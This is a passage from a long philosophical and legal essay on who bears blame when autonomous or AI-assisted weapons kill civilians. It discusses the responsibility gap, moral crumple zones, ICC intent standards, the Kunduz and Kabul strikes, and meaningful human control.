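Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, criticize Sparrow on two points. They first use his example of child soldiers against him. They argue that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in and around Uganda, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to entrust weapons to anyone who lacks the skill and moral competence to use them, even someone who is nearly competent, just as it is negligent to hand a learner driver the keys and walk away.

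Kony is an easy case because he wanted the killings, whereas an officer who sends out a robot may hope that it kills no civilians. The learner driver is therefore the better comparison, and it shows that the officer's responsibility depends on whether she had good reason to trust the machine.

Simpson and Müller then deny that someone must be to blame for every death in war. They use the example of a bridge, which engineers build to a *tolerance level*, meaning how reliable it ought to be given its cost, its usefulness and the people it endangers. If the bridge collapses, the engineer is at fault if he put too much sand in the concrete, and a driver is at fault if she took a seven-ton truck over it despite a five-ton limit. But if it falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, and building it stronger would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere, it may be nobody's fault.

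Simpson and Müller think the same could hold for weapons. If it were morally permissible to use a robot that wrongly attacked one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, nobody would be to blame for those deaths, provided that regulators had set the right standard, engineers had met it and commanders had stayed within the permitted uses. The killings would still violate the victims' rights. Simpson and Müller also distinguish blame from other obligations. A drug company may owe compensation to a patient who suffers a known side effect, even if it did nothing wrong by selling the drug.

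All this depends on why civilians should have to accept the risk. The total number of lives saved is not enough, and an example that they take from the philosopher James Lenman shows why. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that 40 of them will probably die. One policy halves everyone's risk, which leaves 20 deaths. Another nearly removes the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million:

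19,000,000 × (1 ÷ 19,000,000) + 1,000,000 × (1 ÷ 100,000) = 1 + 10 = 11 deaths

Fewer people die under the second policy, but the unlucky million can fairly object that others became safer at their expense. Simpson and Müller therefore require that robots pose less risk to the other side's non-combatants than an all-human force would, and that this risk be as low as technology allows. If both conditions hold, they argue, the non-combatants have no complaint, because their own risk has fallen, even if the soldiers on the side with the robots gained more.

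This is persuasive for civilians as a group, but classifiers make more errors about some people than others. Suppose that 1,000 farmers and 9,000 other people live in a district, and that with human soldiers each of them would have a 1 in 1,000 risk of being killed by mistake. About ten would die. Software cuts the risk to 1 in 3,000 for most people but often mistakes farm tools for rifles, so farmers face a risk of 1 in 250. Four farmers and three others would then die. The software reduces total deaths from ten to seven but quadruples the risk to farmers, who have the same complaint as Lenman's unlucky million. A single accident rate would not show this increase, so a regulator applying Simpson and Müller's principle would have to ask for error rates by occupation, dress and whatever else the sensors confuse.

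Comparing robots with human soldiers fighting the same war can also be misleading. If a government starts a war that it would have avoided had its own soldiers been at risk, the civilians would have been at peace without the robots.

### Commanders and supervisors

Himmelreich (2019) disputes the premise about the commander. On his account, roughly, a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen if she gave a certain order and would not happen if she didn't. The order need not mention the outcome, and she need not have wanted it. A killer who leaves to chance which of two people will die is responsible for the death of either, even if he hoped the other would die. So a commander could control whether a weapon does harm even if it selects its own targets, because she could have kept it on the ground.

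Himmelreich's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the machine's choice cuts the commander off from the result. It is harder to apply to rare errors. If a weapon kills a civilian in one mission out of 1,000, ordering a mission does not reliably lead to a civilian's death. The commander does reliably control whether civilians face the danger. That may be enough to blame her, but she is then to blame for imposing a risk, and it matters whether the risk was reasonable. Himmelreich also limits his claim to cases in which holding the weapon back would have avoided the risk of harm, and he deliberately sets aside the knowledge condition for responsibility. A commander whom the manufacturer misled about the weapon's test results had control in his sense but may still have an excuse.

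Sven Nyholm, another philosopher, objects to treating the machine as an independent agent. In *Attributing agency to automated systems* (2017), he grants that such machines have a kind of agency but locates it in a collaboration in which people supervise the machine and hold authority over it. On this view, the person and the machine are more like a supervisor and a subordinate than a parent and a grown child. Himmelreich points out that Nyholm does not claim to offer a fully worked-out theory. Supervision also has to be real, and in the farmer's case the operator supervised the drone only in name after the link failed.

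Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, likewise bases responsibility on the military hierarchy, in which people at every rank are already responsible for what happens below them. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person agree in advance, in return for the prestige of the office, to answer for whatever the machine does, even if this agreement is her only connection to its actions.

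An agreement can create duties. A guarantor who promises to repay a friend's loan owes the bank the money if the friend disappears, but she has done nothing wrong, and it would be odd to resent her for the default. Similarly, the volunteer in Champagne and Tonkens's scheme could owe the farmer's family an apology, an explanation or her resignation. It is much more doubtful that she could deserve blame, unless she took the post knowing that the weapon was unsafe.

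### Is there really a gap?

Daniel Tigard denies outright that there is a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He thinks the argument for a gap treats responsibility as one thing with fixed conditions, when it is a flexible set of practices. We may ask whether an act shows something about a person's character, whether she can give reasons for it, or whether anger and punishment would be fitting. Someone can be responsible in one of these ways and not another. Tigard argues that people can also extend these practices to new kinds of machines.

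The first half of this is right and useful. If the operator was careful and her mistake was reasonable, punishing her would be wrong, but she can still explain what she saw and why she marked the figure. Someone then answers for the killing even though nobody deserves blame, which meets much of Sparrow's demand on behalf of the relatives.

Extending these practices to machines achieves less. Engineers can retrain the software to stop confusing shovels with rifles, and one could call this holding the software accountable. Sparrow anticipated this problem when he imagined a relative asking whether a machine had been punished enough. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* treats the lack of anyone to punish as a distinct objection to military robots. Retraining the software does not answer that objection, but the objection applies only if none of the people involved is responsible.

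### Extending one's will and handing it over

Nathan Wood (2026) replies in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that even when nobody can guide or stop a weapon after launch, people can remain in control of it, and responsible for it, through the limits they set beforehand. He calls a machine *will-extending* if a competent user decides on a result and the machine achieves it within those limits.

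Wood's main example is a weapon that finds tanks by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A responsible user might therefore keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send it at night when farmers are not on their vehicles. She then tells it to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, he says, she was still in control of the weapon, just as a soldier is in control of a grenade he throws into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that a civilian might be inside. A person can control a weapon without controlling everything that follows from using it. A man who fires blindly into the air also controls his gun, which is why we can call him negligent.

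The opposite is a *will-offloading* machine, one to which people hand over their judgement. Wood's model case is decision-support software, which makes a recommendation before the person has thought about the decision and so influences everything she considers afterwards. If she simply defers to it, he argues, she has stopped acting as an agent even though she approves every strike herself. Experiments on deference to machine advice give this some support, though some participants resisted the advice. Wood accepts that good design and training can keep decision-support software from having this effect.

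On Wood's distinction, the less troubling part of the attack on the farmer was the part with no human present, which is what people usually worry about with autonomous weapons. The guidance software carried out the operator's decision exactly, but the label had made it tempting for her to hand that decision over while she was still fully in charge.

The distinction has two limits. First, Wood assumes that people act in good faith and that the weapon does not go on learning in the field, so he sets aside the machines that worried Matthias most. Second, a planner who sends a weapon against tanks needs information about where the tanks are and when the farmers sleep. If she took the map square and timetable from decision-support software without questioning them, the weapon would carry out her plan faithfully, but she would already have handed the choice of where and when to attack to the software.

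It is also unclear how offloading affects blame. Wood likens people who merely defer to others to cogs in a machine, and we don't blame cogs. But handing over one's judgement is itself an act, and a person may be to blame for it. A bank manager who gives a stranger the combination to the safe did not steal the money, but we would still blame him for giving out the combination. An operator who had time to check the labels but stopped bothering is like the manager. An operator whose superiors gave her two seconds for each of 500 labels did not hand over her judgement, because they never gave her the chance to use it.

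### The moral crumple zone

All of these arguments start from the fear that no one will be to blame. The anthropologist M. C. Elish described the opposite danger, that the wrong person will be blamed. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can serve a similar function for an automated system. The operator takes the blame for a failure over which they had little control, and this protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

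One of Elish's cases is the Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They made serious errors. Elish argues that public attention centred much more on these errors than on the automation that had left the pilots with so little practice at flying by hand.

The tactical director in the F/A-18 case is a military example. An army board wanted to reprimand the director, but other people had chosen the settings that turned an order to prepare into an order to fire.

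*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of the ethics of drone swarms in disaster response, describes how organisations can unintentionally leave an operator formally responsible but with no practical chance to interrupt or disagree. A legal requirement becomes a procedure, and the procedure becomes an on-screen prompt that the operator has to confirm. Longo expects blame to fall on the person nearest the system unless the organisation has explicitly settled who is accountable in which role.

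Blaming no one and blaming the wrong person are opposite errors, but the same event can involve both. If nobody deserves blame but the public demands that someone be blamed, the operator is the easiest person to name. Sparrow feared that armies would likewise punish commanders for things the commanders could not control. A volunteer who accepted responsibility in advance would also be a crumple zone, taking the blame for others. The arrangement would be fairer than usual because she agreed to it, but it would do no more to change the behaviour of whoever built the weapon.

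The idea that operators are scapegoats can also become an excuse, because some of them deserve the blame they get. The drone crew at Uruzgan, for example, did not pass on the screener's doubts, though no machine stopped them from doing so. A fair test is whether a careful person with the same screen and the same number of seconds would have acted differently. If not, the blame belongs to people higher up.

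### Many hands

Blame may also seem to disappear because so many people contributed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the *problem of many hands* in 1980. He was writing about government, where dozens of officials shape a decision and each can blame the others. Thompson wanted to judge officials individually, by what each contributed and whether ignorance or pressure really excused them. He rejected both putting all the responsibility on whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing about the matter, and spreading it over the whole organisation, so that no one in particular has to answer.

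The philosopher Robert Nozick denied that responsibility is a fixed sum, like a bucket from which each person's portion leaves less for the rest. On his view, 100 people who share in a wrong do not necessarily bear one percent each. If two men push someone off a cliff, each of them is fully a murderer, and neither would be less responsible if another man had helped them push.

The farmer's family is owed a fixed amount of compensation, so if the state pays all of it, the manufacturer no longer owes them that money. Blame does not shrink when someone else pays, so the developer would still be just as much to blame for hiding a test result.

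Some people in a large group deserve very little blame, but only because they did little or knew little. For example, someone might label 1,500 pictures in a training set of 150,000, the size that Project Maven first used. If she wrongly marked one rake as a rifle, the mistake might make no measurable difference to the software. Her share of the blame would be just as small if nobody else had done anything wrong. If she deliberately marked every man in a headscarf as armed, the fact that she had not labelled the other 148,500 pictures would do little to excuse her.

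Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone makes a small and reasonable contribution and the contributions together cause a death. The labellers assume that engineers will test the software, the engineers assume that operators will check the labels, and the operators assume that nobody would have given them software that needed so much checking. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it becomes to say who was responsible when it fails. Part of the difficulty is finding out who did what, and better records would help with that. But even with complete records, each person could truthfully say that checking was somebody else's job. Nobody had the job of looking at the whole system, and the person who should have created that job may be to blame if she could have seen that it was missing.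 All of this can happen without a learning machine, as it did at Uruzgan.

### Who answers for the farmer

The table applies these distinctions to five parties in the farmer's case. A person who is not to blame for something can still owe an explanation or a repair.

| Party | What they controlled | What they could have known | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The mark on the figure, and the power to call the drone off until the link failed | That she could see something long and thin but not that it was a gun; the label's error rate, if someone had told her | An honest account of what she saw. She is to blame if she skipped a check that she had the time and means to make |
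| Commander | Whether the drone flew, where and at what hour; how long operators had and what they had to check | That people farm there; that links fail; the label's record, if she had asked | Her reasons for the mission, and a change of procedure before the next one. She is to blame if she sent the drone over farmland without a second way of checking |
| Developer | The word "armed", the list of categories, how sure the software had to be, and what the drone did without a link | From testing, that it confused tools with weapons | Full disclosure of the error rates, and a correction or withdrawal. He is to blame if he did not test for an obvious confusion or kept quiet about it |
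| Data labeller | The labels on particular pictures | That some pictures were unclear; perhaps not what the software was for | Careful work, and a report of pictures she could not judge. She is rarely to blame |
| Procuring state | The purchase, the required tests, the training, the number of staff and the permitted uses | More than anyone else, because it could demand test results and gather reports from every strike | An investigation, an acknowledgement and compensation, whether or not any individual is to blame. Its officials are to blame if they accepted the system without adequate tests |

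Philosophers disagree about whether a state can deserve blame, so the last row refers to officials when it covers blame. The state's other obligations don't depend on the answer, because states keep promises and pay damages even under governments that had no part in the original act.

Who is to blame depends on details the case has so far left open. If the operator had two seconds to judge each figure and had never heard that the labels could be wrong, nearly all the blame falls on the commander and the officials who arranged her work that way. If she had a minute, a second camera that worked in visible light and a warning that one label in five was wrong, much of the blame is hers. If the developer had seen the software confuse shovels with rifles and removed those pictures from the test report, he is the most to blame, and the operator and the commander may both have been deceived.

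In one version of the case there is a real gap in blame, because the farmer was killed even though everyone acted well. The software had passed a demanding test on farm tools, the operator took her time, and a second analyst agreed with her from a different camera, but an odd angle of light made a shovel look like a rifle in both pictures. Careful soldiers with ordinary rifles make such mistakes too. The family is still owed everything listed in the final column, except that there is no one to condemn.

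### Whether distributed agency lessens blame

Suchman and Weber attribute the capacity to act to the whole arrangement of people and devices, but responsibility only to people. Kropp and Renner (2026) go further in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, concluding that responsibility "cannot be attributed to discrete actors", human or digital, and arises within the relations between them. Their example comes from health care. Noah, a boy who washes his hands compulsively, may get a wristband that alerts him when his stress rises. His therapists would depend on sensor data whose processing they barely understand, as well as on his parents, the technicians and Noah himself.

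This suits some responsibilities better than others. No single person can make sure that the wristband helps Noah, so looking after him is a joint task. But suppose a technician knew the sensors were faulty and sent the wristband out anyway. The relations between the parties explain how her act could hurt a boy she had never met, but it is still fully her act. Kropp and Renner's own definition still assigns accountability to someone, namely whoever must answer for the consequences.

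The arrangement between human and machine can lessen a person's blame, but only by limiting her control and knowledge. An operator given two seconds per target has an excuse because nobody can examine a picture properly in that time. Accepting this excuse does not require a theory of agency. But a person who sets up work so that others cannot do it carefully is to blame for the foreseeable results, so examining the whole arrangement will often reveal more people at fault.

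Two hypothetical operators work the same shift with the same screens, software, training and orders. Each has a minute to look at a figure that the software has labelled "armed". The first switches to the second camera, sees that the man is holding a shovel, and does not mark him. The second is bored and marks her figure as a target at once. Only the second operator has anything to be ashamed of, although both worked in the same configuration.

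## Criminal liability when the attacker saw wrongly

Suppose the man the bored operator marked without switching cameras was also a farmer. She is to blame for his death, but an international court would probably acquit her of a war crime because she believed he was a fighter.

### What the prosecution must prove

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Prosecutors must prove that the accused directed an attack, that its object was civilians taking no direct part in the fighting, and that the accused intended civilians to be its object. Lawyers call the outward act the *actus reus* and the state of mind the *mens rea*.

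Article 30 of the statute sets "intent and knowledge" as the general test for a person's state of mind. A person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. She knows a circumstance if she is aware that it exists. The man's civilian status is a circumstance, so the court would have to find that the operator was aware he was a civilian.

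Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out that the Rome Statute punishes the conduct of attacking civilians, even if nobody dies, while the parallel crime in the First Additional Protocol requires death or serious injury. The difference affects people who only supervise a weapon, because the law seems to treat a failure to act as equivalent to an act only for crimes defined by their result. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead goes after a bus full of civilians. A supervisor who lets the attack continue has only failed to act, so her case would fit the Protocol's version of the crime better than the Rome Statute's.

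### An honest mistake

Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means that the accused lacked the required state of mind. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, applies this to a case much like the farmer's. A drone identifies an object as an enemy military vehicle and its operator approves its request to fire, but the target is a civilian car. Coco concludes that the operator would probably lack both the knowledge and the intent that the ICC requires, and that the same would be true if the drone had started the attack itself and she had failed to veto it.

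To serve as a defence, the mistake must be honest, but it does not have to be reasonable. A judge may still treat an absurd belief as a sign that the accused is lying. An operator who mistook a shovel for a rifle would therefore find it much easier to persuade the court that she believed it if a recording showed that her screen had labelled the figure "armed".

The label "armed" would not excuse her if she thought the man was a farmer who carried a rifle to guard his goats, because she would then have known that he was a civilian. Having meant to kill a different civilian would also be no defence.

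### When reliance becomes recklessness

A reckless person sees a risk and takes it without justification. Many European legal systems have a similar idea, *dolus eventualis*, in which someone foresees a possible harm and accepts it. Courts disagree about whether either state of mind is enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness can be enough for criminal liability, notably in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. ICC judges have mostly held that it is not enough. One chamber ruled in the Lubanga case in 2007 that a person could be liable for foreseeing and accepting the risk of a crime (*dolus eventualis*), but another rejected that standard in the Bemba case in 2009 and required the person to know that the crime was almost certain to follow. Justice in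 Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) says the court confirmed the stricter standard in the Katanga case.

The table applies the possible standards to the operator who killed the farmer.

| What was in her mind | Rome Statute, strictly read | If recklessness is enough | If negligence is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| She recognises a farmer and marks him anyway | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
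| She suspects a shovel, has time to check, and marks him anyway | Probably not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| It never occurs to her that the label might be wrong, though a careful operator would have checked | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
| She checks as well as anyone could and is still wrong | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Marta Bo, a legal scholar at the Asser Institute in The Hague, has applied these tests to machine-assisted targeting. Bo (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*, argues for including recklessness and *dolus eventualis* in the Rome Statute's crime. But the Asser Institute's summary of her article, *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, says that even these lower standards would often not cover people who work with such machines. This is because recklessness, in the table's third row,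 requires a person to notice the risk, and automation bias can stop her from noticing it.

An operator who trusts the software completely is therefore harder to convict than one who has doubts. An army that never tells its operators how often the labels are wrong protects them from a charge of recklessness, whether or not it means to. Coco discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Tim McFarland to treat "wilful blindness", where someone strongly suspects the truth but avoids confirming it, as knowledge. No ICC judgment has adopted this reading. Coco adds that even a wilfully blind operator might not have *intended* civilians to be the object of the attack.

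The strict test also works poorly when a commander attacks many people from a list. Suppose he knows that one in five names on a list of proposed targets belongs to a civilian, and he orders attacks on 20 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that he attacks at least one civilian is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 percent. He can be almost certain that civilians will be hit, yet still say of each person that he thought him a fighter. However, ICC judges accepted in Katanga, and later in Ntaganda, that the indiscriminate nature of an attack can be evidence of an intent to attack civilians. That reasoning seems to fit a commander with a known error rate of one in five, though no court has tried it.

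Another remedy would be a new offence, such as "recklessly perpetrating an international crime", which Jens David Ohlin, an American legal scholar, has proposed. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider liability for negligence, or even liability without a guilty state of mind, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. Some early studies found that people who had to account for their decisions showed less automation bias, although others dispute this.

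A negligence offence would cover the bored operator, but it could also turn operators into moral crumple zones, people who take the blame for failures they had little control over. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) borrows the idea of a *forced error*, a human mistake that earlier choices in the system had made inevitable. Negligence, properly applied, should excuse these errors because it compares the accused with a reasonable person in the same circumstances.

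### Commanders and programmers

Article 28 makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than the mental state Article 30 requires, and it would fit a commander who ignored reports of bad labels. But she is liable only if her subordinates committed a crime, and an operator who made an honest mistake may not have committed one.

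On the usual view, the software cannot be the subordinate, because only a human being can. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that "crime" in this context could mean any prohibited act, whoever or whatever carried it out. Coco finds this appealing but reports no support for it in case law.

If a commander knows that a label is false and passes it on to an operator who believes it, the operator's mistake would protect only the operator. The Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime through someone else, even if that other person is innocent.

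Programmers are harder to hold criminally liable. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, observes that they usually work in peacetime, while a war crime must be connected with a particular armed conflict. Bo thinks some programmers could still be liable if they could foresee the crimes, since they keep much control over what the weapon later does.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller doubts that autonomous weapons pose a special problem here. Soldiers already make mistakes for which nobody goes to prison, so he thinks a gap in accountability should worry us only if machines make it larger. Bo replies that the existing gap isn't inevitable, and that people and machines now produce errors together, so counting their errors separately is misleading. She expects courts to look increasingly at failures of supervision and at which risks were foreseeable, though when she wrote,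 nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI-assisted targeting.

### Kunduz, 2015

Two American strikes in Afghanistan show what happened to people who attacked a misidentified target. Neither strike is known to have depended on software's labeling of the target.

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, killing 42 people. U.S. Central Command's investigation, released in April 2016, found that the crew believed they were attacking a government intelligence building that the Taliban had seized. The aircraft had taken off early, without a full briefing, and its data link had failed. After a suspected missile threat forced it further from the city, the coordinates it had received directed its sensors to an open field. The crew looked for a nearby building that matched the description they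 had heard over the radio, and chose the hospital. When the aircraft moved closer again, its targeting system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept to the one they had picked by sight.

About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters that had the hospital on its list of protected sites, but nobody there noticed the match. Hospital staff telephoned American officers some 12 minutes into the attack, but the message did not reach the crew in time. Anyone who kept firing after learning that the target was a hospital would have lost the defence of mistake.

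The investigation concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, said this was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative penalties such as reprimands, removal from command and retraining, but none faced criminal charges.

Votel's reasoning fits the strict reading of the Rome Statute. It would not decide the case in a court that accepted recklessness, because the crew knew that the coordinates and the building did not match. A trial might have established whether they saw a serious risk of hitting civilians.

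### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, an American drone strike killed Zemari Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Ahmadi worked for an aid organisation. Analysts had followed his white Toyota for about eight hours. They believed he was preparing another bombing for the Islamic State and thought the water containers he was loading were explosives. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, at first called the strike "righteous". The military admitted the error on 17 September, after journalists investigated.

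The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of the law of war. He called the strike an honest mistake. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but he thought the child was easy to miss at the time. In December the Pentagon announced that nobody would be punished.

The ICC's strict test does not fully explain the two outcomes. American military law already has offences based on negligence, including dereliction of duty, but commanders chose not to use them after the Kunduz strike. Afghanistan had joined the Rome Statute, which gave the ICC potential jurisdiction over crimes committed there, but in September 2021 the court's prosecutor gave alleged crimes by American forces a lower priority. Both strikes also show the problem of many hands. Bo quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway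 and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe much the same problem throughout the targeting process.

### A weapon that fires before its user decides

All these tests assume that the accused did something and had something in mind when she did it. A weapon cued by brain signals might involve neither an act nor a state of mind. DARPA's threat-warning system only sorted images by a viewer's brain response, and people reviewed them later. An army would create such a weapon if it removed that review and connected the signal to a gun.

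White (2008), in *Brave New World*, examined brain-controlled weapons when DARPA was funding research on controlling machines directly from the brain. By 2000, a monkey with sensors in its brain had moved a robotic arm 950 kilometres away. White thought such weapons were probably lawful in themselves but would erase the distinction between thought and act on which criminal law relies.

He draws on experiments by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet. In the 1980s, Libet asked people to flick a wrist whenever they felt like it and to report when they first felt the urge. Brain activity began about half a second before the movement, but people reported the urge only about a fifth of a second before it. White suggests that a weapon might respond to the earlier activity. In that case:

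1. There may be no *act*, since the law normally requires a willed movement and the weapon would respond before the person willed anything.
2. There may be no *intent*, since conscious intent would come after the shot.
3. There may be no *recklessness* either, since she had no chance to consider the risk.

Libet believed that people could still cancel the movement after becoming aware of the urge. A gun that fired on the first signal would take away that chance. Other neuroscientists doubt that the early activity is a decision. If they are right, Libet's conclusions about free will are weaker, but the gun is even harder to defend because it could fire before the soldier had decided to shoot. The P300, the signal in DARPA's system, is further still from a decision, since a soldier's brain might produce it when she sees a red cross on the roof of a hospital, which she should not shoot at.

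A court can resolve White's first problem by looking for an earlier act. In 1956 New York's highest court let prosecutors proceed against a driver who had killed four children during an epileptic seizure. He had no control of the car then, but he had chosen to drive knowing that he had seizures. The soldier similarly chose to put on the cap and arm the gun. Gaeta likewise argues that the user of an autonomous weapon always carries out the material act of a prohibited attack, even when the weapon hits something the user did not intend.

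Moving the act earlier does not solve the problem of intent. When the soldier put on the cap, she knew at most that the gun might fire at a civilian, which is recklessness or negligence. Her liability therefore still depends on the disputed meaning of Article 30. White proposes widening command responsibility to cover officials who approve a weapon that creates an unreasonable risk of war crimes. He thinks brain-linked weapons may be harder for the law to handle than fully autonomous ones, where responsibility passes more clearly to the commander.

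Such a gun remains hypothetical, but the technology has advanced since White wrote. Gielas (2025), in *Warfare at the speed of thought*, reports that the United States and China are field-testing brain–computer interfaces. Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*, reviews two ways of controlling weapons with them and finds it doubtful how much control over targeting the soldier keeps with one of them. She argues that the soldier becomes part of the means of warfare, and so part of what lawyers must review before an army uses the weapon.

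### Does the law of war need words?

In *Weaponising Neurotechnology* (2014), Gregor Noll, a scholar of international law, asks whether a state that uses neurotechnological weapons can apply the law of war to them at all. This question comes before anyone's guilt. He answers that the state could do so only by adding a review of decisions so thorough that the weapons would lose the speed armies want them for. He thinks the law presupposes a particular kind of embodied cognition, and his subtitle includes the phrase "the loss of language".

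The connection with language is clearest in the proportionality rule. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be *excessive* in relation to the expected military advantage. Someone who applies the rule has to describe the harm and the advantage, compare them, and be able to defend the comparison to others, so a spike in a brain recording does not amount to a judgment that the harm is excessive.

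However, soldiers often fire without such deliberation. A guard who shoots back at a gunman has no time to put his reasons into words, but nobody thinks the law of war stops applying to him. The deliberation took place beforehand, in his training and orders, and he can give his reasons afterwards. Noll's argument works best where there can be no deliberation beforehand and no explanation afterwards. A soldier whose gun fired on a signal she never noticed could explain why she wore the cap, but she would have to read the recording to find out why the gun fired at that man.

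In *Double Elevation*, Ioannis Kalpouzos (2020) argues that the law of war depends on a soldier keeping an individual sense of humanity even while risking his life for the collective. Criminal punishment makes no sense without that assumption, which Kalpouzos also calls a "fiction". He worries about *merged heteronomy*, in which people stay in the loop but their judgement and the machine's become harder to separate. A person can then be present at every decision without exercising the judgement for which the law would punish them.

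Merging does not always remove judgement, though. The operator who switched cameras still used hers.

### The state's responsibility

A state may owe reparation even when no soldier is guilty. Gaeta argues that what an autonomous weapon does when used by a state's armed forces is always attributable to that state, including attacks that the user did not intend. Otherwise, she warns, it would become almost impossible to establish that a state's attacks had broken the law of war. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* describes malfunctions that injure civilians as inevitable in systems this complex, which makes it more important that someone be responsible for them regardless of guilt.

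The state also has duties before anyone fires. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states that have joined the Protocol to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but the Pentagon has its own policy of reviewing weapons for legality. Gaeta raises the possibility of applying Article 36 to individuals, but leaves the idea for others to test. An official who seriously neglected a review could then face prosecution.

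These duties fit the farmer's case better than criminal law does, because one can ask whether the army tested the software on farm tools, or whether a second camera was feasible, without proving what the operator was thinking. An honest mistake can still complicate the question of state responsibility, because lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable error breaches the principle of distinction.

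Liability is hard to enforce because victims seldom have a court where they can sue a foreign army. After Kunduz, the United States paid families about $6,000 for each person killed and set aside money to rebuild the hospital, and after Kabul it offered payments to Ahmadi's relatives. It described these as condolence payments, which are made without admitting legal liability.

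## Meaningful human control

*Meaningful human control* is the demand that people keep enough understanding of, and power over, each use of force to answer for it. Unlike trials and compensation, it applies before a death. The operator who killed the farmer understood too little about the label on her screen, and she had no power over the drone once the link dropped. If people and machines always share control and perception to some degree, modern armies might be unable to meet the demand.

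### How the phrase began

Article 36, the British disarmament organisation, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The British government had promised that weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 wanted it to explain what that control consisted of. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who developed the idea for the organisation, later based it on two premises. One is that a machine should never apply force without any human control. The other is that a person who presses a button whenever a computer tells her to, without understanding the situation, does not have meaningful control.

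States and campaigners took up the phrase quickly, partly because they could agree on it before agreeing on what "meaningful" meant. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a definition in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). It has three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful.
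- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the army has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

The operator in the farmer case made a conscious decision, but not a well-informed one. She did not know whether the long, thin object was a gun, so she could not ensure that the attack was lawful. The attack therefore fails this definition, although it would meet one based only on who decided, since she chose the target herself and nobody overruled her.

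People also disagree about whether meaningful human control is a new principle or just a way of making armies follow existing law. Suppose a weapon attacked only lawful targets for years, but nobody understood how it recognised them. Someone who cares only about compliance might be satisfied, while someone who thinks a person should be answerable for each killing would still object.

### Tracking and tracing

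*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most developed philosophical account. It adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, in which a person controls an action if it comes from a mechanism of her own that responds to reasons. A driver having a seizure lacks this kind of control because she can't respond to a reason to brake, such as a child in the road.

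Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to systems that combine people and machines, and set two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- *Tracing*: it is possible to trace what the system does to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. She can also meet this condition if she was in a position to understand these things.

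Neither condition requires a human to control every step, so mixed control is not in itself a problem. The computer-timed rifle could still meet both conditions, because the computer holds back shots that the shooter would not want to take.

In the farmer's case, the army presumably wanted to kill fighters and spare farmers. Engineers could test whether the system tracked those reasons by filming 100 men with rifles and 100 men with shovels. If the software labelled 95 of the men with rifles and 90 of the men with shovels "armed", it would catch nearly every rifle, but its label would hardly depend on whether there was one. If it labelled only five of the men with shovels "armed", it would be tracking the difference fairly well, and the farmer's death would be a rare failure of a system that mostly responded to the right facts.

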